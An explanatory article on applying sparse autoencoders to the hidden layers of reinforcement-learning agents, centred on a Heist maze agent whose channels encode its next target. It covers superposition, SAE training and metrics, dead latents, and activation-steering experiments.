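# Sparse Autoencoders on the Hidden Layers of Game-Playing Reinforcement Learning Agents

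## What does a sparse autoencoder look for inside a game-playing network?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of another network. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned patterns, and researchers hope that each pattern stands for one thing the other network represents. SAEs are a tool for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Most work with SAEs concerns language models, and DuPlessie (2026) writes in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* that little research has tested how well they work on other networks. Game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning are one example of these other networks. Such an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely.

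In the maze game Heist, an agent has several goals. It must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the matching locks, and then reach a gem. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines the hidden layers of an agent that mastered the game and compares them with SAEs trained on them.

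### From screen to action

The policy is the network that maps what the agent observes to a choice of action. In Heist, the observation is a small colour image of the maze, with three numbers per pixel. A convolutional layer passes a set of small filters over the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and the resulting grid is one channel. Each later convolutional layer does the same to the previous layer's channels, so deeper layers can respond to larger patterns. The Heist agent has five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers, which have no grid and combine the results into a score for each action.

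An activation is the value of one channel at one grid position for one observation. A layer with 32 channels on an 8-by-8 grid produces 2,048 activations per observation. The activations of one channel across all positions form a map, which may have high values where a key lies. The 32 activations at a single position form a list, which together holds what the network has computed about that part of the maze. The SAEs on the Heist agent work on these lists, one position at a time.

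Between layers, the network applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Activations can be negative only before this step, so it matters whether a researcher reads a layer before or after it.

### Features and directions

A feature is a quantity the network represents, such as "a blue key lies here" or "the next target is the blue key". The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any. It is more definite about the format of a linear representation, in which each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of weights over the layer's channels. The activations at a position are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

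A single channel is also a direction, with weight one on itself and zero on all the others. Elhage and colleagues argue that because ReLU acts on each channel separately, it sets these directions apart from others and can encourage features to line up with them. A feature that lines up with a channel is easy to interpret, because looking at that channel is enough. Some channels in image classifiers respond to a single feature, such as a curve of a given orientation.

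A network's individual channels often do not correspond to single features. A polysemantic channel responds to several unrelated features. The term was in common use well before anyone had a tested explanation, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to early work on visualising image classifiers. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the architecture fixes the channels while training chooses the feature directions, and nothing forces the two to match. Polysemanticity can therefore occur even when there are enough channels for every feature. For example, if a network with two channels represents one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71), both channels respond to both features, even though the two directions are orthogonal. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues,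 2025) lists this kind of rotation among the causes of polysemanticity that do not involve superposition.

Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has channels. The directions that represent those features cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap.

### Three features in two channels

The smallest useful case has three features and two channels. Say that the features are "a key lies here", "a locked door stands here" and "the agent is here", and that the network writes them along directions at 120 degrees to each other:

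- key: (0, 1)
- door: (0.87, −0.5)
- agent: (−0.87, −0.5)

Both channels are polysemantic. The first responds to the door and the agent, and the second responds to all three features. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, channel by channel, and adds up the products. The result is 1 when the activations equal that feature's direction and −0.5 when they equal either of the other two directions. The −0.5 is interference between the features.

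Suppose only the key is present, at strength 1. The channels hold (0, 1), and the three readings are 1 for the key and −0.5 each for the door and the agent. ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero. What remains is (1, 0, 0), which is exactly right, and three features have passed through two channels without loss. With two or more features present the result is worse:

| Present (key, door, agent) | The two channels hold | Read back after ReLU |
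|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.35, 0.8) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.17, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When two features are equally strong, each is read at half its strength. When one is stronger, it can push the weaker one's reading below zero, so the weaker one disappears. The fourth row is an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) in which two of three features disappear. A better way of reading the features would not fully fix this, because the three directions sum to zero. As a result, (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produces the same two activations as (0.4, 0.2, 0), and all three features at full strength produce the same activations as an empty maze.

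The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three is present on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1 percent of the inputs with any feature present have two or more. That share rises to 57 percent if each feature is present half the time. "Sparse" here means that each feature is absent on most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements in training. They trained a small network to squeeze five features through two hidden dimensions and recover them. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.3 times its value to its neighbours' readings, which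 a ReLU alone would let through. The network learned to subtract a small constant before the ReLU, which pushes these weak readings below zero so that the ReLU removes them. Without a ReLU at the output, the network is purely linear and never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

### One channel, several meanings

Overlapping directions are one reason why a channel may respond to several things. Two others matter for game-playing agents. In Heist the agent may pursue any of four entities: the blue, green or red key, or the gem. Here are three ways in which two channels could mark whether the blue or the green key is the next target:

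| Arrangement | Blue key next | Green key next | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | (0, 1) | (0.92, 0.4) | 66° |
| Magnitude code | (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 0° |
| Opposite signs | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 180° |

In a magnitude code, the size of an activation along one direction indicates which feature is present. Two features can also share a direction if their activations have opposite signs. A channel is multiplexed if it carries several features distinguished by magnitude or sign.

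The second channel goes from 1 to 0.4 in both of the first two rows. Even if a graph of that channel shows two clean levels, we need the other channels to tell a magnitude code from overlapping directions. This matters for the Heist agent because, according to the thesis summary, the same channels are active for every entity, at levels that depend on the entity. Strongly negative activations also mark the regions of the maze that the agent has yet to visit, so sign carries information there too.

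Elhage and colleagues count two features that share one dimension with opposite signs as a form of superposition. In their toy networks, these pairs are the first overlaps to appear as features become rarer. If both features are active at once, they cancel out, so the channel cannot represent both. An SAE can still handle this case fairly easily, because the two sides of zero are different directions and it can assign a separate unit to each.

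Magnitude codes are harder to accommodate because they break the assumption that a feature is a direction. Elhage and colleagues give an artificial example that stores two quantities in one number by keeping only the first decimal of one and appending the other, so that 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.74. They expect networks to use such schemes rarely. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case in a trained network. The networks in the study had to memorise up to nine symbols and repeat them. To test how a network stored the symbols, the researchers altered its hidden state to swap symbols and checked whether it repeated the changed sequence.

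In networks with 48 or 64 hidden units, swaps that assumed a separate set of directions for each place in the sequence had a success rate that rounded to 0.00. Swaps that assumed a separate magnitude for each place worked in 83 and 87 percent of cases. At 1,024 units, the swaps by direction worked every time. So training can produce magnitude codes, at least in recurrent networks with limited capacity. In these codes, magnitude marked the place in the sequence, but direction still marked which symbol was there. A policy that separates blue from green by magnitude alone would be a purer case than the one Csordás and colleagues found.

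### The sparse autoencoder

If features sit along overlapping directions, the natural remedy is to find the directions and describe the layer in terms of them. An SAE attempts this without labels. It takes the list of activations at one position, computes a longer list of numbers from it, and rebuilds the original from those:

**activations x → latents z₁ … zₘ (nearly all zero) → z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ ≈ x**

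Each latent zᵢ is one hidden unit of the SAE. Its value is never negative, and it has its own decoder direction dᵢ over the same channels as x. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of channels, so an SAE with an expansion factor of four has 128 latents for a layer of 32 channels. Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct x accurately from few active latents.

The two-channel example shows why this pressure could lead to the right directions. Describing a door, (0.87, −0.5), takes two non-zero numbers in terms of the channels, but only one with a latent whose direction is (0.87, −0.5). Over many screens with one feature each, the directions that need the fewest non-zero numbers are the ones the network used. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this on artificial data with known features, and a one-layer SAE learned features almost identical to the true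 ones, as they describe in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, and they suspected that their SAEs were too small or undertrained. Cui and colleagues later proved, for a simplified SAE, that the best solution recovers the true features exactly in the limit where features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. They found that, in general, features shrink or vanish, as in the table of readings above.

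If a policy's features are sparse and each has its own direction, an SAE's latents should mix fewer features than the layer's channels do. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies this reasoning to robots. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes many of them, and an SAE with more latents than coordinates can give each quantity its own direction. The Heist experiments started from a similar expectation, that SAEs would split the shared activity into separate, more interpretable parts. A magnitude code does not meet the second condition because its features share a direction, so a single latent at two levels can reconstruct both (0, 1) and (0, 0.4).

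### Games as a test

A game program holds the true state of the game at every step, including the position of every wall, key and piece. A researcher can compare a latent with that record, or move a key and see what changes. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model ought to represent.

Researchers can know the exact board position and still describe it in terms the network does not use, as happened with the board game Othello. A network trained to predict legal moves had evidently formed a model of the board, yet linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained with labels, failed to identify whether a square was black, white or empty. That looked like evidence against linear representation. Neel Nanda, in another comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, reports that the probes succeeded once he asked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

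Games may also be a poor test because there could be little superposition to undo. Walls, the agent, three keys, three locks, a gem, four possible next targets and four directions of movement make seventeen features, fewer than the Heist agent's 32 channels. The agent may well represent things nobody would think to list, but it is not obvious that its features need to share channels. Bereska and colleagues used SAE activity to estimate how many features a layer effectively holds per neuron. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the estimate did not rise above one, even when the researchers compressed the networks. They suspect that the inputs were not sparse enough.

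Game features are often dense as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition, and "the next target is the blue key" is not rare. One of the four entities is always next, so these four features are each active a quarter of the time on average. But no two of them are ever active together, and collisions caused the problems in the two-channel example. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on mutually exclusive features, the networks tended to overlap those features in particular, with negative interference where possible. A policy could therefore store its possible targets in superposition even though one of them is active at every step.

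## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on a hidden layer of a policy?

Researchers train an SAE after the agent's own training is over, because the directions the SAE has to find would change if the policy's weights kept changing. They freeze the weights, let the agent play, and record one layer's activations at every step. The SAE learns from these activations alone.

### Collecting activations

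The choice of levels determines which features appear in the data and how often. Some Heist levels have no keys or locks, so the gem is the only target. An SAE trained only on those levels would have no blue key to represent. Even in a full mix of levels, a target that takes longer to reach remains the agent's next target for more steps, so it contributes more data.

Some games also need added randomness. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie studied an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, where the enemies' movements depend entirely on the player's moves. Without added randomness, the frozen agent plays the same game every time and scores exactly 2,130 points, so thousands of games would hold no more information than one. DuPlessie therefore recorded 20,000 games with a 25 percent chance, at each decision, that the agent's previous action would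 repeat. This varied the games but kept them close to the agent's normal play.

DuPlessie switched off the fully random actions the agent had used to explore during its own training. Such actions can take an agent into situations it would rarely reach otherwise, and the SAE would then use latents to represent those situations. The mazes in Heist already vary, so either kind of randomness is less necessary there.

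Consecutive frames are another difficulty, because most of the picture stays the same from one step to the next. The Ms. Pac-Man agent chooses an action only on every fifth frame, which reduces the repetition. Shuffling the recorded activations also helps, because each training step then uses activations from many different moments. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports that shuffling a store of a million activations was important for long texts.

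Shuffling doesn't change how often each situation appears in the training data. If a wall stays in view for 200 steps, it counts 200 times, while the step when the agent picks up a key counts once. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, faced a similar imbalance in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images. Most image positions, such as those in the background, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favoring those with large activations. This is riskier in a policy, where a small activation may be informative. If strongly negative values mark the parts of a maze the agent has yet to visit, values near zero mark the parts it has already visited, and this sampling would leave out many of them.

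Because game frames are repetitive, splitting them at random into training and test data leaves nearly every test frame with a close copy in the training data. Holding out whole games or levels avoids this.

### One position or the whole layer

In a convolutional layer, the input to an SAE is usually the list of channel activations at one grid position. The same encoder and decoder process every position, so the SAE is a pair of 1×1 convolutions (convolutions whose filters cover a single position). Each latent then has its own map, just as each channel does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) uses this arrangement for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. Each latent in that SAE has a 10-by-10 map that matches the squares of the level, so it is easy to compare with a channel's map or with the true positions of the targets.

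Earlier filters gather information from surrounding squares, so the activations at one position may represent a key several squares away. An SAE trained on single positions can therefore learn features about other squares, but it can't capture a feature that is spread over many positions. For example, the Sokoban agent also estimates how much reward it has yet to collect. Linear probes on a whole layer explained between 97.7 and 99.7 percent of the variance in this estimate, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained between 41.0 and 79.2 percent. Probes on the average of each channel over the board explained between 95.2 and 99.5 percent. The researchers suspect that the successful probes indirectly measured how many squares the agent would step on. An SAE that reads one square at a time can represent whether the agent will step on that square, but not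 how many squares it will step on in total.

The alternative is to flatten the layer into one list, which has 2,048 numbers for 32 channels on an 8-by-8 grid. A latent could then represent a total, or a relation between two distant positions. However, a key in one corner and a key in another are now different patterns in the SAE's input, so the SAE may need a separate latent for each of the 64 positions, each with fewer examples to learn from. With an expansion factor of four, the flattened version has 8,192 latents and about 34 million weights, compared with 128 latents and about 8,000 weights for the version that reads single positions. Each frame also provides only one training vector instead of 64.

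Fully connected layers have no spatial positions, so the SAE must take the whole layer as input. DuPlessie used the last hidden layer of the Ms. Pac-Man agent, which has 512 neurons. Latents in this layer have no map showing where something is in the picture. However, each action score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so a latent that favours moving left raises that action's score by the same amount per unit of activation on every frame. A researcher can calculate this amount from the weights.

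Training an SAE on only some of a layer's channels saves computation, but the SAE can miss part of a feature that is spread across more of the layer. InceptionV1 divides some layers into branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. Later SAEs trained on all the branches together showed that many features were spread across them. Even the latent most concentrated on the branch under study had only about 80 percent of its positive weights there. A similar problem could arise in the Sokoban agent, which has three recurrent layers with a separate set of SAEs for each. If a feature is split between layers, no single SAE receives all of it.

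### The encoder, decoder and loss

The most complete public recipe for an SAE with an L1 penalty is the one that Tom Conerly and colleagues describe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). For an activation vector x, the SAE computes:

**latents: z = ReLU(Wx + b)**

**reconstruction: x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ**

**loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖)**

W holds the encoder weights, b and c are lists of constants called biases, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The double bars mean the length of a vector. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to lower the average loss over the data.

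For the door at (0.87, −0.5) in the earlier example, the L1 penalty is λ with a single latent along that direction. With two latents along the channels, it is 0.87λ + 0.5λ, or 1.37λ, so the penalty favours the single latent.

Including the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty prevents the SAE from lowering it by rescaling alone. If the penalty counted only the activations zᵢ, the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder direction. This would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the latents sparser. An earlier solution was to fix every direction's length at 1. Conerly and colleagues instead let the lengths vary and multiply each activation by its direction's length in the penalty, which they believe was their most important change. After training, they rescale each direction to length 1 and adjust the encoder to match, so that the latents' activations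 are directly comparable.

During the L1 warm-up, λ rises linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5 percent of training, or 10,000 steps of the default 200,000. This is probably because the decoder directions start out random, and a full-strength penalty could push latents to zero before they represent anything useful.

The penalty also makes the latents' values too low, an unwanted effect called shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has strength a and that one latent, with value z, points exactly along its direction, with length 1. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 for a strength of 1 and 0.3 for a strength of 0.4. The values stay in the right order, but any strength below 0.1 gives a value of 0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that shrinkage got worse as they increased the penalty.

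TopK avoids shrinkage by dropping the L1 penalty. The SAE computes its latents, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimizes only the reconstruction error. Anthropic researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online publication for interpretability research, that TopK balanced sparsity and error better than the L1 penalty. One drawback is that k is the same everywhere, so a blank stretch of wall gets as many active latents as a position with a key, a lock and the agent nearby. A later recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses JumpReLU, which sets each latent to zero if it falls below its own learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary.

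For a policy, researchers may also want the latents to relate to behaviour. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a linear layer to predict the agent's action scores from the latents, and adds the prediction error to the SAE's loss with a weight of 0.1. This discourages the SAE from dropping small activations that affect the agent's choices. However, it also makes a link between latents and actions weaker evidence about the policy, because the training encourages such links.

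Researchers usually rescale the activations before training, and the choice of method can matter a great deal for a magnitude code. Conerly and colleagues multiply the whole dataset by one constant, so that the average vector length is the square root of the number of channels (about 5.7 for 32 channels). A given λ then has roughly the same effect in different networks, and the vectors keep their relative lengths. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which trains SAEs on robot policies, instead subtracts a learned bias from each vector, centres it on its own average, and divides it by its own length. If the learned bias is zero, the SAE can no longer distinguish the two keys in the earlier example, because the blue key's (0, 1) and the green key's (0, 0.4) both become (−0.71, 0.71).

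### Choosing the width and the sparsity

The SAE in the earlier example, with 128 latents for 32 channels, gets 64 training vectors from each frame on an 8-by-8 grid, so 100,000 frames supply 6.4 million. The Sokoban agent's 10-by-10 grid supplies 100 vectors per frame. Conerly and colleagues' default of 200,000 steps, with 4,096 vectors per step, uses about 819 million vectors. Without reuse, that would take 12.8 million frames on the 8-by-8 grid. Researchers can instead train on a smaller set many times, as Gorton did with about 500 passes over the same data.

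The number of latents needed depends on what the layer represents. With 128 latents, there would be room for the seventeen obvious features of Heist and many others. Gorton used expansion factors from two to eight, and the Sokoban study tested 16, 32 and 64, which give up to 2,048 latents for 32 channels.

When a layer is small, researchers need to rule out a trivial solution in which the SAE's latents just copy the channels. For a layer with 32 channels, an SAE with 64 latents can reconstruct every vector perfectly by using one latent for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values. An SAE with 128 latents can do the same and leave half its latents unused. This solution needs one active latent for every nonzero channel, so enough pressure towards sparsity rules it out if a sparser description exists. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that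 the usual trends break down when the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the layer.

The opposite extreme also has a trivial solution. An SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, can assign a latent to every point in the data. This solution too gives a perfect reconstruction, but the same paper points out that it has no structure at all. An SAE trained on a small game's policy could come closer to this solution than one trained on a language model, because the game has fewer distinct local situations to memorise.

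With TopK, researchers set the number of active latents directly. With an L1 penalty, they have to try several values of λ and see what each produces. Anthropic gives these results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model:

| λ | Average number of active latents | Normalised reconstruction error | Share of the model's performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
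| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

Comparing losses does not show which row is best, because changing λ changes what the loss measures. Conerly's group chooses the value of λ that produces the most useful latents for later analysis. The Sokoban researchers kept SAEs that explained more than 90 percent of the variance and whose latents looked interpretable on inspection. A poor choice of sparsity can make latents merge or split features.

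### Measuring the result

L0 is the average number of active latents per input vector. If the SAE takes each grid position as a separate input, an L0 of 8 on an 8-by-8 grid means an average of 512 active values per frame. Under TopK, L0 is at most k. Under an L1 penalty, L0 can be unstable because a latent barely above zero counts as fully active. Conerly and colleagues found pairs of SAEs that differed by less than 1 percent in error and L1 penalty but by 30 percent in L0.

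Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation vector, x̄:

**variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)**

Explained variance is 100 percent for perfect reconstruction and zero for always guessing the average. Large variations dominate this measure. If the identity of the next target accounts for 1 percent of the variance, an SAE can lose it completely and still score 99 percent. The denominator should also subtract the average. If it were ‖x‖² instead, and the average vector were ten times as long as the typical deviation from it, an SAE that always output the average would score about 99 percent.

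Performance recovered tests whether the policy still works. Researchers replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction at every step of the game, let the agent play, and compare scores:

**performance recovered = (score with SAE − baseline score) / (original score − baseline score)**

This is the game version of a measure for language models, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues define in terms of prediction error. Their baseline is the network's performance when every activation in the layer is set to zero. They argue that replacing the activations with their average would give a better baseline, because setting them all to zero disrupts the network so much that almost any SAE does well by comparison. For games, the baseline can also be a score of zero, which makes the measure a simple ratio.

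Suppose an agent averages 9 points, and 8.4 with the SAE. The simple ratio is 93 percent. If the agent scores 1 with the layer set to zero, and we use that score as the baseline, the SAE recovers 92.5 percent of the difference between the baseline and the original score. If the agent scores 6 with the layer set to its average, and we use that as the baseline instead, the SAE recovers only 80 percent. The SAE is the same in all three cases, so a percentage means little unless we know the baseline.

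The result exceeds 100 percent whenever the agent scores higher with the SAE than without it, as it did at one of the two Heist layers. The simplest explanation is chance, since researchers estimate both scores from a limited number of games. But the reconstruction can also be better for the score than the original activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a result above 100 percent at one site in the language model Gemma-7B, where they found that replacing the activations with their average improved the model's predictions on the test data. The SAE could therefore have improved the predictions by removing information from the activations.

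Random interference can raise an agent's score. DuPlessie's Ms. Pac-Man agent scored 2,130 points when it had full control, but an average of 2,227 when a quarter of its actions were repeats. A simple ratio of the two scores would put the agent at 105 percent of its full-control performance, with no SAE involved. The first score comes from the only game possible under full control, so the agent may have been unlucky in it.

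Performance recovered can also be high despite considerable error, because a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action will act the same as long as that action stays on top. But a single changed action can alter the rest of the game. Comparing the agent's chosen actions on the same recorded frames, with and without the SAE, separates these two effects.

### Why latents die

A dead latent never becomes active on the test data. Since a finite test misses rare situations, the count of dead latents is usually somewhat too high. Conerly and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million vectors, and fewer than 1 percent of their latents did. About 80 percent of the latents in DuPlessie's Ms. Pac-Man SAE were dead.

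Dead latents tend to stay dead because a small change to an inactive latent's encoder weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient gives no direction in which to adjust them. But this does not explain why some SAEs have many more dead latents than others. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different networks. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, while 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

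They traced the difference to activations with a large constant offset. Let μ be the average activation vector and wᵢ the encoder weights of latent i. With the biases at zero, the input to the latent before ReLU is:

**wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)**

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second carries information about what is on the screen. In one example, a channel stays near 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that channel receives a constant +10 and is always active, while one with a weight of −0.01 receives −10 and is never active. Which of these happens depends on the SAE's random initial weights.

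TopK makes this worse. A latent can have a positive input on many frames and still die, because the few latents most closely aligned with the offset always fill the k places.

Simon and colleagues measure the offset by γ, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive the expected share of latents that are dead before training begins:

**dead because of ReLU ≈ Φ(−C/γ)**

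**dead under TopK ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)**

Here Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. C depends on the number of test vectors and is about 4.26 for 100,000 of them. The value of t is higher when k is a smaller share of the latents. For 128 latents with k = 8, t is about 1.53. The formulas then give the following shares:

| γ | Dead because of ReLU | Never among the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
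| 5 | 20% | 75% |
| 20 | 42% | 91% |

These figures are rough for a layer of 32 channels, because the derivation uses approximations that work best in many dimensions. Across 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for deaths due to ReLU and 0.89 for deaths under TopK.

Training can revive dead latents, because the SAE's bias can gradually learn to cancel the offset. This took a few hundred thousand steps when γ was low, but when γ was 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after two million steps. A common remedy is to add a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss. This did little when γ was this high, because it did not make the bias learn faster.

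To centre the activations, researchers subtract the average activation vector from every input, or equivalently set the SAE's bias to that average before training. This removes the constant offset, so each latent's input initially varies around zero. On AlphaFold3, centring cut the initial share of dead latents from 98 percent to under 5 percent. On the protein model ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured more of the 187 known biological concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192 latents (100 versus 73).

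Centring failed on one network, the genomic model Evo1, where 73 percent of latents were still dead at the start. Nearly all the variance in Evo1's activations lies along 4 of 4,096 directions, so latents that point in other directions are never among the top k. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions solved this.

This study did not include a game-playing policy, so the following points about policies are inferences. After a ReLU, every channel that is ever active has a positive average. This alone is a mild problem, because ReLU produces a γ of only about 0.7 when a channel's inputs are normally distributed around zero. Channels that stay high over most of the maze, whatever is happening in the game, are a more serious problem. Before the ReLU, strongly negative activations over large regions could have the same effect. But if these activations rise towards zero as the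 agent visits each region, part of the offset becomes variation, which lowers γ. Researchers can measure γ in one pass over the recorded activations. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) already centres the activations of robot policies before training its SAEs.

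## What do the raw channels of a maze agent with several goals encode?

Before the Heist study, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found channels in an agent with a simpler task that track its target. The agent in their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, was rewarded only for reaching a piece of cheese. It played Maze, which, like Heist, belongs to the Procgen collection of randomly generated games.

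### The cheese channels

During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares in the top-right part of the maze. When it was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. It behaved as if it had two goals, although it had only ever been rewarded for reaching the cheese. Three distances in the maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

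The network has 15 convolutional layers. Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels on a 16-by-16 grid, and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner. The action changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly through the position of the cheese, but they carry a little other information.

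When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, the agent often walked towards the matching part of the maze. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each correct step to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the real cheese to the chosen square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

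Jacob Hilton and colleagues had already found the same redundancy in an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020). They edited the weights to remove the agent's response to buzzsaws, and the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent. The share was 32.20 percent when they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, so the edited agent evidently still had some other way to detect them.

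Maze has only one object worth reaching, the cheese, so a channel that marks any object worth reaching would look exactly like a channel that marks cheese. Researchers can tell the two kinds of channel apart in a game with several such objects.

### Four entities in the same channels

*EnvGen* (2024), a paper on training agents in environments that a language model designs, reports that an agent in Heist scores only for stealing the gem, not for collecting keys. Jonathan Shock supervised the University of Cape Town thesis on the Heist agent. Ben Sturgeon probably wrote it, since his profile on the funding site Manifund describes a master's degree with Shock on the interpretability of reinforcement learning models.

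The agent has a reduced version of the usual network for this game, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, following Hilton and colleagues. It trained for about 800 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and reached an average reward of 9.99. The small network could not learn the game from a fixed set of a few hundred levels, so the researchers trained it on an unlimited supply.

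That supply may affect how readable the network is. Hilton's group trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether directions in one layer had a clear meaning. They found clear meanings for 4 to 53 percent of the directions in agents trained on 100 levels, and for 70 to 96 percent in agents trained on 100,000. The group calls the link "highly unproven", but if it holds, the Heist agent was a good place to look for channels with clear meanings.

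The first Heist experiment used a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and an entity at the end of one arm. The agent walked through the maze once. At each step, the researchers ran the network on four versions of the image, each with a different entity at the same spot, and averaged each channel's activations over all positions. The entities shared channels rather than each having a separate set. A channel's four averages rose and fell together over time, but at different levels. The correlation between them averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last two convolutional layers.

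These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They measure how closely the curves rise and fall together, and some of that similarity is inevitable because the agent takes the same steps through the same maze in all four versions. They also ignore any constant difference between two curves, so they don't measure the gaps that distinguish the entities.

The gaps show that the channels respond to an entity's identity, but as with the two keys in section 1, we have to compare channels to tell whether they form a magnitude code. Suppose that replacing the blue key with the green one changes the averages of three channels by (3, 1, 2). If replacing blue with red changes them by (6, 2, 4), the entities lie along one line and only the size of the change distinguishes them. If it changes them by (1, 4, −2), every channel still has a separate level for each entity, but the entities lie along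 different directions. The angle between the two lists of changes would distinguish these cases.

### Adding a constant to a whole layer

If the level of a channel determines the target, changing the level should change the target. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one entity in each arm and no locks, so that the agent could go straight to any of them. It still collected the blue key first in 93 percent of trials, as its training had taught it. They then added the same number to every activation in a layer, across all channels and positions:

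| Layer | Number added | First entity collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

Steering towards the gem worked best in conv1a, the first layer, where it succeeded in up to 50 percent of trials, compared with at most 3 percent in conv4a. These are the best results from a sweep over many values, and the researchers could not predict which value would lead to which entity. The agent still navigated the maze except at extreme values, where it more often collected nothing. The researchers also tried the method that Mini and colleagues had used on the cheese agent, which adds or subtracts the difference between activations with and without an object, but it gave much less precise control.

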